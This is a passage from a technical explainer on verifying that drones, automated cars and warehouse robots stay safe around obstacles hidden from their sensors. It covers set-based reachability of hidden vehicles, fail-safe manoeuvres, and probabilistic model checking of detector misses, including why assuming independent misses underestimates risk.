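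The visibility margin also relies on the boundary of known space moving back when the drone looks at it. At the warehouse corner, the shelf determines where that boundary lies, so turning the sensor may reveal nothing new. The part of SEAMLiS that protects the margin controls only the sensor's heading, not the drone's speed.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in simulated rooms of 24 m by 18 m, with 10 to 15 known obstacles and 5 to 25 hidden ones. The drones had a 70° field of view, a sensing range of 4.5 m and a braking distance of 0.56 m. They ran 100 trials for each of six settings, which combined one, two or three drones with two ways of assigning goals. Drones using SEAMLiS explored the room in every trial without a collision.

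The trials compared SEAMLiS with two other policies for where the drones face. When the drones always faced the most unmapped space, teams of two collided in 47% of trials and teams of three in 100% under one way of assigning goals. Under a second way, the figures were 37% and 41%. When the drones always faced their direction of travel, they never collided but also never finished in time. In most settings, SEAMLiS was only slightly slower than the policy of facing unmapped space. With three drones and the second way of assigning goals, it averaged 43 s, compared with 38 s for that policy's successful trials.

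A single drone that always faced unmapped space had no collisions in either set of 100 trials, so these trials are not evidence that SEAMLiS prevents collisions for a drone flying alone. The paper does show such a crash in a separate example with a 50° view. Drones using SEAMLiS overlapped space they had not yet mapped, on average 4.33 times per drone in one three-drone setting. Kim and colleagues attribute these overlaps to the simulation's time steps and simplified map.

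Two small Crazyflie drones also flew around a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m. One drone hit the cylinder when the sensor turned at a constant rate, but both avoided it with SEAMLiS. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, from which software calculated what an onboard sensor would have detected.

The flight's settings violate the theorem's range condition, so the flight does not test the theorem. A top speed of 1.35 m/s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² give a braking distance of 0.61 m, but the simulated sensor reached only 0.25 m. Adding the radii of the drone and the cylinder brings the required range to at least 0.98 m. The drones may have flown more slowly, but the condition uses their top speed, so the theorem still gives no guarantee.

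SEAMLiS does not cover moving hidden obstacles, because its model defines hidden obstacles as static. Once a drone has seen that a space is free, its map keeps that space marked as free unless the drone detects an obstacle there. In the simulations, a person walking towards a drone at 1.5 m/s would add about 1.3 m to the distance it needs, which a 4.5 m sensing range could easily allow for. But a longer range would not protect the drone from someone who walks into mapped space while the sensor points elsewhere.

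## Verifying a path past vehicles that may be hidden

Hidden traffic is easier to bound than hidden people on a warehouse floor, because cars mostly stay in their lanes, drive in one direction and keep close to a speed limit. A map can supply all this information in advance. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) uses it to check whether an automated car's planned path is safe from vehicles the car cannot see. For each place where a vehicle could come into view, the software calculates everywhere that vehicle could go in the next few seconds. It accepts the path only if the path avoids all these areas.

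The method extends *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (Althoff and Magdici, 2016), which computed reachable sets starting from exactly known positions and speeds.

### From the edge of the view to a virtual vehicle

The software first computes the area visible to the sensors. In the paper's simulations, a roof-mounted sensor covers 360° up to 50 m, so this area is a disc minus the regions hidden by buildings and other vehicles. The software then finds where the border of the visible area crosses the lanes on the map. Each crossing is a line segment, or edge, through which a hidden vehicle could drive into view.

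Many edges do not matter for the planned path. The software discards an edge if at least one of the following is true:

- Its lane neither leads to nor crosses any lane that the car is using or will use.
- Traffic in its lane does not have right of way.
- It lies behind the car in the car's own lane.
- Traffic in its lane drives out of the visible area at that point, not into it.
- Another edge on the same side of the same lane is further forward.

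Wrongly discarding an edge could invalidate the proof, while keeping one unnecessarily only adds computing time. Keeping only the foremost edge in a lane is safe because a vehicle further back can never get ahead of one that starts at the foremost edge at top speed. The rules about right of way and the car's own lane are instead based on blame. They leave out vehicles that could hit the car but whose drivers would be at fault, an idea that Orzechowski and colleagues take from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

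At each remaining edge $e$, the software places one virtual vehicle. It gives this vehicle a range of values for position, heading and speed:

$$s_e \in [s_1, s_2], \qquad \psi_e \in [-22.5°,\ 22.5°], \qquad v_e \in [0,\ 1.1\,v_{\text{lim}}].$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two ends of the edge, $\psi_e$ is the heading relative to the lane, and $v_{\text{lim}}$ is the speed limit. The ranges cover every speed from stationary to 10% above the limit. Orzechowski and colleagues rejected sampling many virtual vehicles with random speeds and positions, because verifying a path that way would take too much computation.

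### Where the virtual vehicle could go

The software computes two over-approximations of the area that the virtual vehicle could occupy. One relies on the grip of the tyres, which limits how hard any vehicle can accelerate, brake and corner in total. If a vehicle starts at position $s_0$ with velocity $v_0$ and its acceleration never exceeds $a_{\max}$, then after $t$ seconds it lies in a circle with centre and radius

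$$c(t) = s_0 + v_0 t, \qquad r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2.$$

Orzechowski and colleagues set $a_{\max}$ to 10 m/s². For a range of starting speeds, the software draws a polygon around the circles of the slowest and the fastest vehicle. The polygon covers a whole time step, so it includes the positions the vehicle could occupy between the start and end of the step. The software then widens the polygon to allow for every heading in the range, places a copy at each end of the edge, and takes the smallest convex shape that contains both copies.

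The other over-approximation assumes that the vehicle follows its lane and never exceeds its top speed. The software measures distance along the shortest route through the lane, which cuts the inside of every bend, so no real vehicle in the lane can get further than the software calculates.

Each set contains every position that the vehicle can reach under the assumptions, so their overlap does too. Using the overlap avoids many false alarms. For example, suppose a hidden car starts at 15.4 m/s, 110% of a 14 m/s speed limit. After 2.25 s, the circle extends 60 m ahead of the car's starting point and 25 m to either side of its path, far beyond the road. The lane-following set extends only about 35 m ahead and stays within the lane.

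### A verified manoeuvre in reserve

Every path that the software checks has two parts. The car follows its intended motion for 0.1 s, the time until the next planning step, and then performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. If $E(\tau)$ is the area that the car occupies at time $\tau$ and $O_i(\tau)$ is the area that vehicle $i$ could occupy, the path passes when

$$E(\tau)\cap O_i(\tau)=\emptyset \quad\text{for every vehicle } i \text{ and every } \tau\in[t,\,t_f],$$

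where $t_f$ is the time at which the car reaches the safe state. The vehicles include those the car has detected as well as the virtual ones.

The proof that the car always has a safe option works by induction. Suppose the car is following a path that has passed the check. At the next planning step, the planner looks for a new path that also passes. If its first attempt fails, it gradually changes the intended acceleration towards that of the fail-safe manoeuvre and tries again. If it finds a path, the car follows it and has a new verified ending; otherwise, the car carries out the ending from the previous step.

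That ending is still safe even though the view has changed, because the earlier check included every position that any relevant vehicle could reach before the car is in a safe state. A vehicle that has come into view since then was already inside one of those sets of positions. A car that starts in a safe state with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has a verified manoeuvre to follow. As in the Simplex architecture, the proof does not depend on the quality of the planner.

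A full stop is a safe state only while the car stays out of other traffic's way. Once it has started to cross or join another lane, stopping would leave it in the path of an oncoming vehicle. The planner then has to verify that the car can complete the manoeuvre with a large enough gap.

The braking rate of the fail-safe manoeuvre determines how far ahead the software must predict, and so how much of the lane must be clear. Orzechowski and colleagues chose a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s², at which the simulated car stops in 2.25 s from its target speed of 9 m/s.

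| Fail-safe braking | Time to stop from 9 m/s | Distance covered by a hidden car at 15.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 69 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.25 s | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s | 17 m |

Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would require a clear view of 69 m, more than the sensor's 50 m range. Full braking at 8 m/s² would require only 17 m but would be unpleasant for passengers.

The same calculation applies to a warehouse with marked lanes for forklift trucks. Suppose the trucks have a speed limit of 3 m/s and the software assumes they may reach 3.3 m/s. The warehouse robot from the earlier examples takes 1.2 s to react and stop from 2 m/s, and a truck at 3.3 m/s covers about 4 m in that time. At the simplified corner, the scanner can see 4 m into the cross-aisle only once it is within 25 cm of the end of the shelf.

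### Three simulated junctions

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in simulations of three junctions based on real roads in Germany. In the first, the car joins a main road from a side road. The main road has a speed limit of 14 m/s. A container, which the researchers doubled in size to make the problem harder, hides the traffic approaching from the east. The car gets an adequate view of that traffic only about 2 m before it joins the lane.

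A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed for the first 2.1 s, then braked as hard as it could when a car appeared from behind the container. Stopping from 9 m/s takes about 5 m even at 8 m/s², so the planner's vehicle could no longer avoid a collision by braking. Only the other driver could have prevented it, and a driver who was speeding by 10% or on a wet road might have failed.

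With the virtual vehicle, the car began to slow down as soon as its path overlapped the area that a hidden vehicle could reach. It stopped in time and gave way when a real car appeared. If the main road was empty, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s and continued once it could see far enough to the east. At that speed, the fail-safe manoeuvre takes only 0.7 m.

A car that approaches slowly takes longer to get through the junction. For example, a car 4.5 m long that crosses a lane 3.5 m wide, starting at 2.4 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s², occupies the lane for about 1.9 s. In that time, a hidden car at 15.4 m/s travels 29 m. The slow car therefore still needs most of the 35 m view, but now because of the time it takes to cross rather than the time it takes to stop.

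The second junction is a crossroads in a residential area, where the limit is 11 m/s and drivers give way to traffic from the right. A house hides the lane on the car's right. The car slowed down a lot but got across. Orzechowski and colleagues consider the slowing appropriate, because junctions like this usually have at least stop lines, and the real one has traffic lights.

The third simulation used the same crossroads, but another vehicle drove past and temporarily blocked the view to the east. The car slowed down more than it did for the house alone. Part of the eastern lane had been visible a moment earlier, but the software did not use that information. A follow-up paper, *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking*, adds a memory of earlier observations.

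The car never collided while using the method. However, its planner did not slow down early enough, so the car activated the fail-safe manoeuvre even when no hidden vehicle was present. The evidence is limited to three scenes with a perfect simulated sensor. As of 2018, a test on a real vehicle was planned but had not been done.

### Drivers and errors outside the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the software detects every vehicle inside the visible area. Suppose it misses an oncoming car. While the car is beyond the edge of the view, the virtual vehicle's set contains it. Once the car enters the view, the software starts a new set at the edge of the latest view, behind the car. If the car is travelling at top speed, it stays ahead of the new set all the way to the junction. No set then contains the car, so the software may accept a path that leads to a collision.

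*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* suggests shrinking the field of view by a small margin, so that the software treats the outermost visible strip as hidden. This would help with cars that the detector misses near the border of the view, but not with cars that it still misses after they have crossed that strip.

The right-of-way rule leaves a different kind of gap. The check protects drivers who have priority over the automated car, but not the car's own passengers if another driver fails to give way. If the automated car is on a main road and a side road has to give way, the software discards the edge on the side road. No set then includes a driver who ignores the give-way sign, so the car may pass the junction at full speed.

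*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden behind larger vehicles. In October 2023 a bus in San Francisco hid a car, and in February 2024 a delivery truck there hid a cyclist. In April 2024 a stationary SUV in Phoenix hid a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. The collision reports contain no findings of fault, but if the Waymo car in Phoenix had priority, the right-of-way rule would have excluded the turning vehicle from the check.

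The proof also depends on the assumed top speed. A driver doing 20 m/s on the main road of the first simulation would cover 45 m in 2.25 s, 10 m more than the set allows for. The software can place virtual vehicles only on lanes in its map, so the proof does not account for vehicles coming out of a hidden driveway that the map omits.

### Stopped cars, cyclists and pedestrians

Some of these sets happen to cover cyclists, because the virtual car could move in the same way as a cyclist who rides in a car lane, in the right direction and below the speed limit. But the 2018 method does not create a virtual vehicle for a cyclist on a separate path or a pedestrian on a pavement. It also omits a stopped car that could be in the way just round a bend in the automated car's own lane, because the software discards edges where traffic drives out of the visible area.

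Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extend the method to all these cases. Their map has separate layers for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The software finds where the paths in each layer cross the border of the view and places what they call phantoms at the relevant edges. A phantom can be a moving vehicle, a stationary one ahead in the car's own lane, a cyclist or a pedestrian. An engineer can also add a door to the map as the start of a path, to cover people who might come out of it.

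A phantom pedestrian can start moving in any direction at up to 2 m/s. At the warehouse corner, the robot could keep its speed of 2 m/s when people walked at no more than 1.5 m/s. If they can move at 2 m/s, it would have to slow down, because a person could cover 2.4 m before it stopped, which is more than the distance left between the robot and the nearest hidden point.

Koschi and Althoff also use traffic law to make the predicted areas smaller. They represent each rule as a separate constraint that the user can switch off. By default, they assume that vehicles do not exceed 120% of the speed limit, reverse, or use lanes for oncoming traffic, and that vehicles keep a safe distance when they merge in front of the automated car. For each detected or phantom vehicle, the software computes one reachable area per group of constraints and takes the overlap. Leaving out a rule enlarges the overlap,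 so the prediction still over-approximates lawful behaviour.

The simulation used a city junction with a sensor range of 33 m and several vehicles blocking the view. The software created 3 moving phantom vehicles, 2 phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms. It did not allow the oncoming phantom vehicle to turn left, because the automated car had right of way. This prediction would also exclude a collision like the one in Phoenix if the automated car had priority. The simulation had no map layer for pedestrians, so it did not test the part of the method that covers them.

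### When someone breaks the rules

The software monitors whether road users keep to the assumptions. If one violates a constraint, the software relaxes or removes it for that road user, which enlarges the predicted area. For example, if a car is travelling at 130% of the speed limit, the software raises the car's assumed maximum speed to 140% of the limit. According to the project page for CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool that implements this kind of prediction, the larger areas leave the automated car less room to drive.

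This safeguard requires an observation, so it cannot adjust the limits assumed for a phantom. The default limits apply to a hidden driver or pedestrian until they come into view, when it may be too late to brake. Sufficiently generous defaults therefore matter more for hidden road users than for visible ones.

Koschi and Althoff recorded how often visible road users exceeded the limits during test drives near Munich. The percentages below refer to their predictions for each type of road user, and the new values include any margin the software added to the measurement.

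| Assumption | Default | How often the software relaxed it | Average new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motor vehicle's speed relative to the limit | 1.2 | 0.21% | 1.43 |
| A pedestrian's maximum speed | 2.0 m/s | 5.83% | 3.39 m/s |
| A pedestrian's maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 6.91% | 2.18 m/s² |
| A cyclist's maximum speed | 12.0 m/s | 0.27% | 12.92 m/s |
| Cyclists stay on mapped paths | yes | 31.07% | – |

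Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to measurement errors and an incomplete map. Even so, the pedestrian figures suggest that the default maximum speed of 2 m/s is too low for someone who may run out from behind an obstacle. The highest new value was 6.78 m/s, more than three times the default. In the earlier *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018), the recorded movements of 400 pedestrians always stayed within the predicted areas.

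The last row of the table indicates a problem with the map. The software often dropped the assumption for cyclists because the map contained no path for them. It can drop the assumption for a cyclist it has detected, but it can place a phantom cyclist only where the map has a path, so it places none for a hidden cyclist on an unmapped path.

### Tests on real cars

In November 2018, a self-driving BMW 5 Series used the method in a car park. It followed a fixed path at 2 m/s with a planner that ignored pedestrians. A separate check added a braking manoeuvre to each planned path and let the car proceed only if the combined path avoided everywhere a pedestrian could walk in the next 1.6 s. When a pedestrian blocked the path, the car stopped, then drove on after they had moved away. The car drove itself throughout the test, but the pedestrian was in plain view.

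Koschi and Althoff ran a larger test on public roads in March 2019. A BMW 7 Series made four trips along a 17 km route with speed limits of up to 27.8 m/s. Over 29,818 planning steps, the software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms, including stationary ones. A prediction with a 2 s horizon took an average of 9.86 ms on a processor running at less than half its normal speed.

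The test shows that the software can handle many phantoms in real time, but provides little evidence about occlusion. The visible area was a fixed rectangle around the car, and the software did not subtract the space hidden behind other vehicles or buildings. The method also did not control the car, because the authorities had not yet given permission. The researchers planned the paths afterwards from the recordings, so other drivers never had to react to a car that slowed down for phantoms.

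The planner found collision-free paths in all but a few situations. In one failure, the map data did not include who had priority, so the prediction allowed an oncoming car to cut across the automated car's lane, leaving no safe path. Dropping the assumption that other drivers respect priority would protect the car from those who don't, but on some roads the car would then be unable to find a path that passed the check.

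### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Several newer planners keep the fail-safe induction but try to avoid sudden braking. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* builds a tree of possible speed profiles. Each branch has to work if the road is as predicted and no hidden vehicle appears. Each branch also needs a fallback manoeuvre at its end that is safe whatever a hidden vehicle does. From the branches that meet both conditions, the planner chooses the one that minimises its objective function.

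The paper compares three planners in a simulation of a car approaching a crest at 14 m/s. The view ahead shrinks from 50 m to 15 m, and in one version a stationary vehicle is behind the crest. The car brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, so it needs 22.4 m to stop from its initial speed. To be able to stop within 15 m, it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

With the planner that ignored hidden vehicles, the car kept its speed and could not stop in time. Adding a safety check prevented the collision, but after about 2 s the car braked hard even when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again. With the tree planner, the car slowed down in advance and did not need the emergency intervention. The simulation has a single lane and perfect detection, so it tests how smoothly the car drives more than the safety guarantee.

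Other papers combine the same kind of check with different planners. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans an exploration path and a fallback path together. *SanDRA* (2025) uses set-based prediction and fail-safe manoeuvres to check driving decisions made by a large language model. Its guarantee, like Koschi and Althoff's, covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

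Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, train a neural network to estimate reachable sets, aiming to save time without losing much accuracy. But if the network's estimate is even slightly too small, it is no longer an over-approximation and the proof fails.

Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, use a program that searches for the single lawful movement of a hidden vehicle that would cause the automated car the most trouble, even if the car made its best response, rather than covering every hidden vehicle with a set. They tested it on eight scenes recorded by Waymo cars. In six, it found a hidden vehicle that would hit the car on its original path but that the car could avoid by changing its motion. In the other two, it found no lawful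 movement that led to a collision. This does not prove that none exists, because the program tries only a limited number of movements.

The warehouse robot needs a version that does not depend on lanes, since people on foot can walk anywhere. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, require only an upper bound $\bar v$ on the speed of hidden obstacles. Their software encloses each hidden region in a convex polygon and moves every side outwards. For a prediction $s$ seconds ahead, the polygon is

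$$\{\,q \ \mid\ a_\ell^{\top} q \le b_\ell + r_{\text{col}} + \bar v s \ \text{ for every side } \ell\,\},$$

where $a_\ell$ is the outward direction of a side, $b_\ell$ gives its position, and $r_{\text{col}}$ accounts for the size of the robot and the obstacle and for measurement errors. A backup manoeuvre, such as braking, has to stay outside the growing polygons and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. The software uses control barrier functions to keep such a manoeuvre available, as Safari and Hoagg did to avoid walls, but it also accounts for moving obstacles and for the limits of the brakes.

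Moving the sides outwards is conservative because it covers more than a person could reach, especially at the corners. A person walking at 1.5 m/s can get 1.5 m from a right-angled corner of the hidden region in one second, but the corner of the polygon moves 2.1 m. The polygon also covers extra area because it grows straight through shelves.

The proof guarantees that a safe command exists between sensor updates, but the software has to check the robot's state again after an update changes the polygons. If a pallet truck suddenly blocks the view of the floor beside the robot, the new polygon may overlap the backup manoeuvre and the check may fail. The robot could then carry out the last manoeuvre that passed, as in the induction of Orzechowski and colleagues. Kim, Park and colleagues report that their method completed the task more often than five alternatives at every obstacle density tested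 in randomised simulations. In hardware experiments, it adjusted the robot's motion before the hidden obstacle came into view, and the robot reached its goal safely.

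## Missed detections as probabilities

The guarantees for hidden people and vehicles assume that the robot detects everyone in plain view, but real detectors sometimes miss people. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, though they cannot mark on a map where it will. Probabilistic model checking uses these estimates to calculate the probability of an accident.

### A farm robot with harmful lamps

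*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. The light controls powdery mildew, a fungal disease, but it damages human eyes. The robot works at night, driving along each row and then crossing to the next. According to an earlier hazard analysis, the risk is greatest when the robot changes rows while a worker approaches from the side. The robot may then detect the worker too late to switch off the lamps. Late detection is also the danger at the warehouse corner, but here the light can injure the person before the robot touches them.

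The model divides the surroundings into three zones by distance from the robot. The green zone begins at 7 m, the yellow zone lies between 3 m and 7 m, and the red zone is everything closer than 3 m. The model counts an injury as soon as someone is in the red zone during a row change.

Adam and colleagues describe the behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, as three state machines that advance with a shared clock:

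- The human machine moves a person from out of range through the green and yellow zones to the red one. A determined person comes closer at every opportunity. A person who is aware of the danger enters each of the outer zones with probability 0.5 and the red zone with probability 0.3.
- The robot machine spends ten times as long driving along rows as changing between them. It pauses when the detector reports someone in the green or yellow zone.
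- The detector machine reports a person with one fixed probability in the green zone and another in the yellow zone.

A program called RoboTool translates the diagrams into a Markov chain for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM then computes

$$P_{=?}\,\big[\,F\,(\text{person in red zone}\ \wedge\ \text{robot changing rows}\ \wedge\ \text{ticks}=t)\,\big],$$

where $P_{=?}$ requests a probability, $F$ means "at some point" and $t$ is a number of clock ticks.

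With no working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. Adam and colleagues compared this case with two detector settings:

| Detector | Detection rate, green zone | Detection rate, yellow zone | Reported risk reduction | Safety integrity level claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 10 times | 1 |
| High-performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 times | 2 |

Making people more aware of the danger also lowered the probability, but not to an acceptable level.

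Because the formula specifies $\text{ticks}=t$, PRISM computes the chance that someone is in danger at tick $t$, which can be much lower than the chance that they have been in danger at any time so far. Suppose there is no detector and a determined person stays in the red zone. The robot changes rows during about one tick in eleven, so the probability of danger at any single tick is about 0.09. If the robot chose independently at each tick whether to change rows, the chance of at least one change within 20 ticks would be about 0.85. Replacing $\text{ticks}=t$ with $\text{ticks}\le t$ in the formula would give the probability of danger at any time up to tick $t$.

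### Whether a calculation can earn a safety level

Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for equipment that performs safety functions. For a function that has to act only occasionally, level 1 allows it to fail in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the cases where it is needed, and level 2 in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Risk reductions of 10 and 100 times are therefore at the bottom of levels 1 and 2, with no margin.

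The model alone cannot justify either level. Adam and colleagues chose the rates of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.99 to represent an average and a good detector, and did not measure them on a particular one. PRISM therefore calculates an injury rate from an assumed detection rate, even if its arithmetic is exact. The approach probabilities are also assumptions, and they already include the effect of the robot's visual and audio warnings. A safety level also applies to a finished system, and the standard requires evidence about hardware failures and how the engineers developed the software, which does not exist while the design is still a concept.

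Adam and colleagues intend the method mainly for that early phase, where it helps engineers compare improving the detector with improving the warnings and estimate how good the detector would have to be. They leave building the detector and verifying its performance in operation to later work.

Measured rates would not be enough either, because in the model the chance of detection is the same at every tick, whatever happened at the tick before. In practice, a worker hidden behind a stack of crates is likely to still be hidden at the next tick.

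### Misses that come together

Suppose that 10% of the people who approach the robot stay occluded until it is too late. The detector finds the others with probability 0.4 per step in the green zone and 0.7 per step in the yellow zone, and everyone spends three steps in each. The chance that the robot misses a person throughout is

$$0.1 + 0.9\times 0.6^3\times 0.3^3 \approx 0.105.$$

An engineer who measured the detector over all approaches would find average rates of 0.36 and 0.63, because the detector never finds the hidden tenth. With these averages and independent steps, the model gives

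$$0.64^3\times 0.37^3 \approx 0.013.$$

The average rates are correct, but the result is about eight times too low.

The error is far worse with a better detector. The table repeats the calculation for one that finds 99% of visible people at each step.

| Chance of missing a person at all six steps | Rates 0.4 and 0.7 | Rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone visible | 0.006 | 0.000000000001 |
| 10% hidden throughout | 0.105 | 0.100 |
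| Same averages, independent steps | 0.013 | 0.0000017 |

When a tenth of the people are hidden, the better detector lowers the true probability only from 0.105 to 0.100, whereas the independent model predicts an almost 8,000-fold improvement. Even a perfect detector can reduce the risk at most tenfold in this example, compared with having no detector. Reducing it further would require changing what the robot can see, for instance by clearing the crates from the end of the row or mounting a second sensor there.

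This kind of error always goes in the dangerous direction. Let $m$ be the chance of missing a particular person at each look, constant during one approach but different from one approach to the next. The true chance of missing someone in all $n$ looks is the average of $m^n$ over approaches, while the independent model raises the average of $m$ to the power $n$. Because $m^n$ is a convex function,

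$$\mathbb{E}[m^n]\ \ge\ (\mathbb{E}[m])^n.$$

For more than one look, the two sides are equal only if $m$ is the same for everyone.

Occlusion is only one reason why $m$ varies. A detector may repeatedly fail on a worker carrying a large panel, or on everyone who stands against a low sun. With the tracker described in the first section, fourteen misses in a row led to a crash. If misses were independent and each had probability 0.1, the probability of such a run would be $10^{-14}$. If the detector always missed one in every thousand stopped cars, it would be at least 0.001.

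Assuming that misses are independent causes less error when hidden people come into view before the robot has to react. Suppose the tenth of people who are hidden become visible at the edge of the yellow zone. The true chance of missing someone then falls to 0.008, and a model that assumes independence and uses the new averages gives 0.007. The number of people still hidden when the robot has to react therefore matters much more than the number hidden at some point.

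The remedy is to model the cause of the misses. A Markov chain can include a random step at the start of each approach that sets whether the person is hidden, keep the result in its state, and use a different detection rate in each case. This gives the correct 0.105. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) similarly uses a separate probabilistic model of the perception software for each environment condition. The engineer still has to know which conditions matter and how often each occurs.

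### From test images to probabilities

Detection rates usually come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the software gave each answer in each true situation. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) showed how to use such a table to build a Markov chain of the whole system. A model checker can then compute the probability that the system meets its safety requirements. Their example is a car driving past a pedestrian on the pavement.

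Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the approach to TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for guiding aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far it has turned away from it. The researchers sorted the estimates into a few classes and counted the results for 11,108 images. For the heading, they found:

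| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Each percentage becomes a transition probability. If $C[s,\hat s]$ is the number of images with true state $s$ and reported state $\hat s$, the model uses

$$\alpha(s,\hat s)=\frac{C[s,\hat s]}{\sum_{s''}C[s,s'']}.$$

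The model no longer contains the camera or the network, so it stays small however large the network is. At each step, the model draws a reported state from $\alpha$, the controller steers according to that report, and the aircraft moves from its true state. PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35°. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

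Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples and that operating conditions match those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the second assumption by adding a step that validates the guarantee in a deployment setting.

The assumption that steps are independent also affects a safeguard in the taxiway model. Before the controller uses an image, a check inside the network tests for signs that the estimate may be wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 18% of the test images failed. The heading estimate was correct for 70% of all test images and 76% of those that passed. The printed model allows ten attempts, and ten independent failures have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun causes the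 first failure, it will probably cause the next nine as well, so real aborts could be much more common than the model predicts.

An error that never appears in the test data may still be possible. The test data contained 398 images of the aircraft far to the left of the centre line, and the network reported none of them as being to the right. If the true error rate were 0.75%, a set of 398 independent images would still contain no such mistake about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the safety probabilities, but they leave out transitions that never occurred in their data. They also describe the network as never mistaking left for right, although the counts in their appendix include eight images where it did. Their interval calculation could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

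A single table for a pedestrian detector would mix people at 2 m with people at 20 m, so Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, use a separate table for each range of distances. They also count facts that the planner needs, such as "there is a pedestrian", instead of individual objects. If three people stand together, the car has to stop whether it detects one of them or all three. An engineer could calculate the chance of detecting at least one from the rate for single people, but only by assuming that the three misses are independent, and one shelf may hide the whole group. Counting how often the software reports any pedestrian avoids this assumption. In the resulting Markov chain, they still assume that detections at successive time steps are independent.

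Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out what the detector must achieve. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called PACTI that takes a minimum probability of safety for the whole system and derives a requirement for the perception software, in the form of a confusion matrix. Another method in the survey uses no probabilities. It assumes the network could report anything and works out which sequences of reports keep the aircraft safe. For the warehouse robot, such a requirement could be that the detector never misses a person three times in a row. A test engineer can check recorded data for violations, including those caused by persistent occlusion, which an average miss rate would hide.

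### Intervals instead of single rates

Even representative data leave two errors in the model. A detection rate measured on a limited number of images differs from the true rate, and a single rate for a range of distances ignores how detection changes within that range. For example, a detector might find 94% of people at 2 m but only 86% at 3 m, so an average of 90% would overstate the chance of detecting someone at 3 m. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows for both errors.

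An interval Markov decision process can model missed detections by giving each transition a lowest and highest possible probability. The model can also include possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities, such as which of two neighbouring grid cells a car enters. A model checker finds the lowest and highest probability of staying safe across all permitted combinations of transition probabilities and open outcomes.

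The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into bins, for example by distance to the obstacle.
2. For each bin $s$, calculate a confidence interval $[\underline p_s,\bar p_s]$ for the detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. If the final result may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ and there are $|S|$ bins, each interval may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha/|S|$.
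3. Fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data, and measure how much it changes within each bin. Widen the interval by this amount, $\delta_s$, at both ends:

$$[\,\underline p_s-\delta_s,\ \bar p_s+\delta_s\,].$$

Suppose a warehouse detector finds 900 of 1,000 people at distances between 2 m and 3 m. With ten bins and a permitted error of 5% for the whole model, each interval needs 99.5% confidence. The second step gives an interval from 0.87 to 0.92 for the detection probability. If the fitted curve falls from 0.94 to 0.86 within the bin, the third step widens this to between 0.79 and 1. The probability of missing a person at three successive time steps could then be as high as about 0.009, whereas the measured rate gives 0.001.

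Narrow bins need little widening in the third step, but each contains fewer images, which makes the interval from the second step wider. With 90 detections in 100 images, that interval would already run from 0.79 to 0.97.

The theorem states that the true probability of safety, $P_{\text{sys}}$, satisfies

$$P_{\text{sys}}\in\big[P^{\min}_{\text{abs}},\,P^{\max}_{\text{abs}}\big]$$

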